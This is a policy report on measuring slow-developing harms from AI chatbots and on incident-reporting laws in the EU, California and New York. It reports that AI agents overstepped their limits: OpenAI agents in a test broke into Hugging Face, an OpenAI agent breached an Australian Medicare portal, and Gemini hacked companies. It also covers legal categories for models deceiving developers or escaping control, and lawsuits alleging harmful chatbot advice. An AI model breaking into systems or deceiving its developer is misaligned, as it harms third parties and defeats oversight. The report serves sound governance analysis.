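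Examining conversations one at a time protects privacy but hides harm that develops slowly. Sharma and colleagues had to study each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone had asked Claude to write one message to a partner or every message for six months. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly cover individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

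Supervisors can get much of the useful information without seeing users' conversations. A company can calculate how many users it flags, how many it flags repeatedly and how these numbers differ by age, then send only the totals. These totals pose little privacy risk if the company leaves out very small groups, so supervisors should start with them.

Linking chatbot use to health records needs stronger protection. With users' consent, a company could send a statistics office each person's weekly use and flags, but not their messages. The office would add hospital records and return only totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for the Dutch student grants. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, and someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to give meaningful consent. It would be better to ask for consent when people open an account and let them withdraw it later.

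### What supervisors have asked for

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Commissioner Holyoak had called for a study of how companion chatbots affect young people's relationships, mental health and well-being.

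The FTC asked companies about users' ages, the time users spend with companion chatbots and how common sexual conversations with minors are, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*. It also asked how the companies test for and monitor harm. The answers could provide a useful starting point, but a single study can't show a trend. The FTC set no completion date when it began the study, Ben Lennett of Tech Policy Press reported.

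California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts. But the law does not require them to report the number of users or conversations, so a rise in referrals could reflect wider use or a more sensitive classifier. If a chatbot ignored every suicidal user, its operator would report no referrals. The count would be much more useful if operators also reported the number of users and an estimate, from a random sample, of how often the chatbot should have made a referral but did not.

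State attorneys general have gone to court instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities.

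OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It accepted that no system is perfect and called for industry-wide rules. It also cited its own figures, including that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Those figures don't refute the allegations, because someone who mostly uses ChatGPT for homework could still come to harm in another conversation. The allegations don't establish that ChatGPT caused the harm, and the estimates, transcripts and trial described above can't settle whether it did.

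The suits could reveal internal records, though patients' families waited more than two years for many of the documents they wanted from UnitedHealth. A settlement could also impose new duties, as when Meta agreed in August 2026 to strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. States could use a settlement to require OpenAI to report figures regularly.

No regulator appears to regularly receive both the number of users and the rates of distress, delusion or reliance from chatbot companies. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents are unlikely to produce these figures, because someone can slowly lose their independent judgement without any single reportable event. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are a reasonable template for what to request. A supervisor would need such estimates every quarter, broken down by age and topic, with the classifier's error rates, the share of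 users flagged repeatedly and the actual rate of bad answers.

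## Incident-reporting law for advanced AI in the EU and the United States

Incident-reporting laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to report events, such as a death or a model escaping its developer's control. They do not require companies to report rates, such as quarterly estimates of distress among chatbot users. A slow-developing harm is therefore reportable only if one of its cases meets the legal threshold or an authority treats the whole pattern as a single incident.

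*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Several American states have since adopted it too.

### Who must report, and how fast

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, policing and decisions about welfare benefits. *Article 3* of the Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

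The provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider has established a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate and correct the fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and tell the Commission about every serious incident.

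Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act requires them to do so "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

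California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois use the same definition. Both take effect at the start of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

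| Law | Who reports to whom | Threshold | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authority, or to the AI Office for some systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Provider to AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
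| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer to a new state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring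 and incident reports, but those articles cover only high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so the duties can have little practical effect before December 2027.

Supervisors need the time too. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, after the legal deadline, and had not finished it by summer 2026. That summer, the Future of Privacy Forum could identify only eight of the 27 member states as having notified the Commission of a contact point for the Act, three of them provisionally.

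### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

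*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the threshold was hard to meet. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, which left only the category for deception. An incident qualifies under that category only if the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met the first two conditions, but they find the condition on catastrophic risk hardest to satisfy.

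They also object that the law can put investigation before reporting. A company may need a full investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive, yet a report is meant to give the government a reason to investigate. Even if an incident had been reportable, the report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the investigation also covers Anthropic and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

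It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it did, but that similar future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably fits none of the four results in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

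The Hugging Face breach was sudden, had an identifiable victim and soon became public. If lawyers can't agree on whether it was reportable, a company that finds a small change in its model's error rate can easily conclude that it has nothing to report.

### Three months without notice in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of this only in September. OpenAI had known for about a month before it emailed a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

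None of the laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. If a similar law had applied, Australia would have learned of the breach about two weeks earlier with a 15-day deadline and almost four weeks earlier with a 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the one to three months before OpenAI discovered the breach, because the deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A slow harm could go undiscovered for years.

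### A benefits error that crosses no threshold

Suppose a benefits agency in one EU country decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 5,000 of them. It then buys a model to help staff check claims, and wrong refusals rise by 10%, to 5,500 a year. After two years, the model has cost 1,000 people money they were entitled to. None of them can tell that the model caused their refusal, because the agency would have wrongly refused 10,000 others in those two years without it.

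The American laws would not cover this case. The model's provider is probably not a frontier developer, nobody has been injured in the sense the laws require, and the losses don't come from a single incident. Even if each person lost $10,000, the total would be $10 million, or 1% of the damage threshold.

The EU's definition is more promising, because it covers a "malfunctioning" as well as an incident, and includes harm that a system causes indirectly. A model that leads staff to refuse too many people is arguably malfunctioning. But the malfunction must still lead to one of the four results in the definition. A wrong refusal may break national benefits law without breaching an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. If the extra refusals fell mainly on one ethnic group, the provider might have to report unlawful discrimination, but it would discover this only by comparing groups.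 Someone who loses their income may also become seriously ill, though the provider is unlikely to hear about it or connect it with the model.

The Act's term "widespread infringement" refers to the "collective interests" of individuals, which makes it sound better suited to this kind of harm. But it requires a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries, so one national agency's mistakes would not qualify, no matter how many people they affected.

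*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. In the benefits case, counting wrong refusals could reveal the harm early. The formula from the first section gives about 640 expected wrong refusals for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise. An agency that knew about every wrong refusal would reach that number in less than seven weeks. If it learned only of those overturned on appeal, and one in ten were, it would take about 15 months, provided the share of people who appeal stayed the same. In either case, no individual refusal would look like a serious incident.

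Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They ask how to count harm from one model when the harm "is spread across many people", and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. They also find that the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models focuses narrowly on harm to users. In the benefits example, the users are the agency's staff, so a similar form could leave out everyone the model had harmed.

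### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act has a better chance of catching the benefits error, because it requires providers to look for problems that nobody has reported. The provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use (European Commission, *Article 72*). Beyond the events that someone has noticed and reported, this monitoring can cover ordinary decisions, which supply the denominator and, with records from before the model's launch, the base rate.

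The duty requires only data that let the provider check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Suppose the provider of the benefits model has promised that at least 94% of decisions made with it will be correct. If 5,500 out of 100,000 decisions are wrong refusals, accuracy is 94.5%, ignoring claims the agency wrongly approves. The model still meets the promised accuracy, although 500 more people a year lose their benefits. The provider will also depend on the agency for much of the evidence, since the agency knows which refusals it later reversed.

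Each provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, but the Act does not list what the plan must contain. It originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of mandatory elements by February 2026. Under the Omnibus, the Commission instead has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template. If it takes until then, providers will have three months to prepare before the first high-risk rules apply.

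The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, which the provider keeps and supervisors can request, along with logs the provider holds. But Article 72 does not require the provider to send supervisors the monitoring data, its analysis of the data or a regular summary. A supervisor who reads only the plan will learn how the provider intends to look for problems but not whether it has found any. Banks, by contrast, must send the ECB their test results every year.

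The Commission could close part of this gap through the template. For a benefits model, the plan could commit the provider to obtaining monthly counts of decisions, refusals and later reversals, and to comparing them with counts from a fixed period before launch. It could also set how large a change must be to trigger an investigation. The Omnibus has made it easier to compare ethnic groups, because it lets providers and deployers of any AI system rely on the Act's exception for using sensitive data to check for bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Omnibus doesn't require them to check.

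### What 480 past incidents reveal about monitoring

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs of monitoring and reporting in real failures. The study started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on press reports. It narrowed these to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring a deployed system.

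Software then searched the reports for keywords and combined the results with other information in the database, such as how people had discovered each incident. It rated the incidents against parts of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The possible ratings were compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant and insufficient evidence.

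| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a report under Article 73 | 82.9% of those where the researchers considered it applicable |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% |
| Too little evidence to judge compliance with GDPR | 92.2% of the 219 it covered |
| Discovered through internal monitoring | 5.0% |

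Of the 24 incidents that organisations discovered through their own monitoring, 87.5% were at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring plausibly contributes to compliance, though they warn that the sample is small and that well-run organisations may both monitor and comply. A more basic problem is that their software used the method of discovery to help decide whether an incident complied, so incidents discovered through internal monitoring were likely to count as compliant almost by definition.

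The 77.1% also doesn't measure how often companies broke the law, because the high-risk rules had not started to apply when these incidents happened and the sample isn't limited to the EU. Journalists have little reason to describe a company's monitoring, so its absence from their articles is weak evidence that it didn't exist.

The database also omits most faults that monitoring catches before they cause harm. Suppose internal monitoring catches 900 of 1,000 faults before they hurt anyone, and journalists write about the other 100. A study of those articles would find almost no sign of monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Many faults in a cloud service harm nobody, so that figure isn't directly comparable, but it shows how much findings about monitoring depend on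 whose records one uses. The 480 incidents are better evidence that the public usually can't find out whether anyone was monitoring a system when it failed.

### Proposals to widen reporting

GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover cases like Hugging Face. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and checks that developers fix what went wrong and that others learn from it. These changes would help little with the benefits error, because someone still has to notice a near miss. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would help more with slow harm. A supervisor who becomes suspicious after two years can't reconstruct the earlier error rate if the provider has deleted the records.

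*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends a system in which developers and downstream users report failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour. It argues that governments could start small and expand the system without a large new agency. It cites social media as a warning, because companies had no duty to monitor harm systematically and policymakers reacted only after crises such as those over mental health. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports adverse event reporting. It suggests that existing regulators could act on many of the reports, and that thresholds could depend on a model's number of users as well as the computing power used to train it.

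An incident-reporting system would probably uncover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But, as with drugs and medical devices, people would report an injury only if they suspected the product, and someone whose benefit claim is denied may not know that a model was involved.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, focuses on who should report incidents. It responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They want reports from the whole supply chain, since developers may never learn of incidents involving downloaded models. This would help in the benefits case, because the agency has the appeal results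 and the provider may not.

Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of the information. Their proposal is for unreleased models, but periodic reporting suits slow-developing harm better than any change to the definition of an incident, because the reports can include totals.

Sidhu and colleagues offer their own reporting template and monitoring guidelines. They also explain that existing templates differ so much because people disagree about what a report is for. If a report only needs to alert an investigator, a product number and a short description may be enough. To find patterns across many incidents, a supervisor also needs to know how and where people were using the system, recorded in the same categories every time.

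### Burden, secrecy and liability

Companies have reasonable objections to wider reporting. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the EU's definition of a serious incident, which leaves important terms vague or undefined. Latham & Watkins point out that the Commission's draft template is extensive and the deadlines are short. Filling in a form may also leave staff less time to stop the harm, so Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice first and the details later.

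Treating every wrong refusal as a serious incident could also overload supervisors. The benefits agency's 5,500 cases a year would produce about 15 reports a day, and the authority would have seven days to act on each. About ten in eleven would describe mistakes the agency would have made without the model. A monthly table of decisions, refusals and reversals would take far less work to produce and read, and would contain the evidence the individual reports lack.

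Secrecy is a harder problem. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need assurance that reports won't expose trade secrets. But they criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on that information. Reporting totals would at least reveal less than filing detailed incident reports.

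Reporting can also create legal risk. A company that breaks the EU's reporting rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people harmed by its system may sue, according to Latham & Watkins. According to the law firm act legal, the Commission's template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant's lawyer might still find the report useful. A company that monitors carefully will discover more problems, and so may expose itself to more lawsuits. GovAI proposes pilot schemes that protect companies which report early and candidly. To cover slow harm, such a scheme would have to protect a provider that reported a rising error rate before it knew the cause, but not if it then left the error uncorrected.
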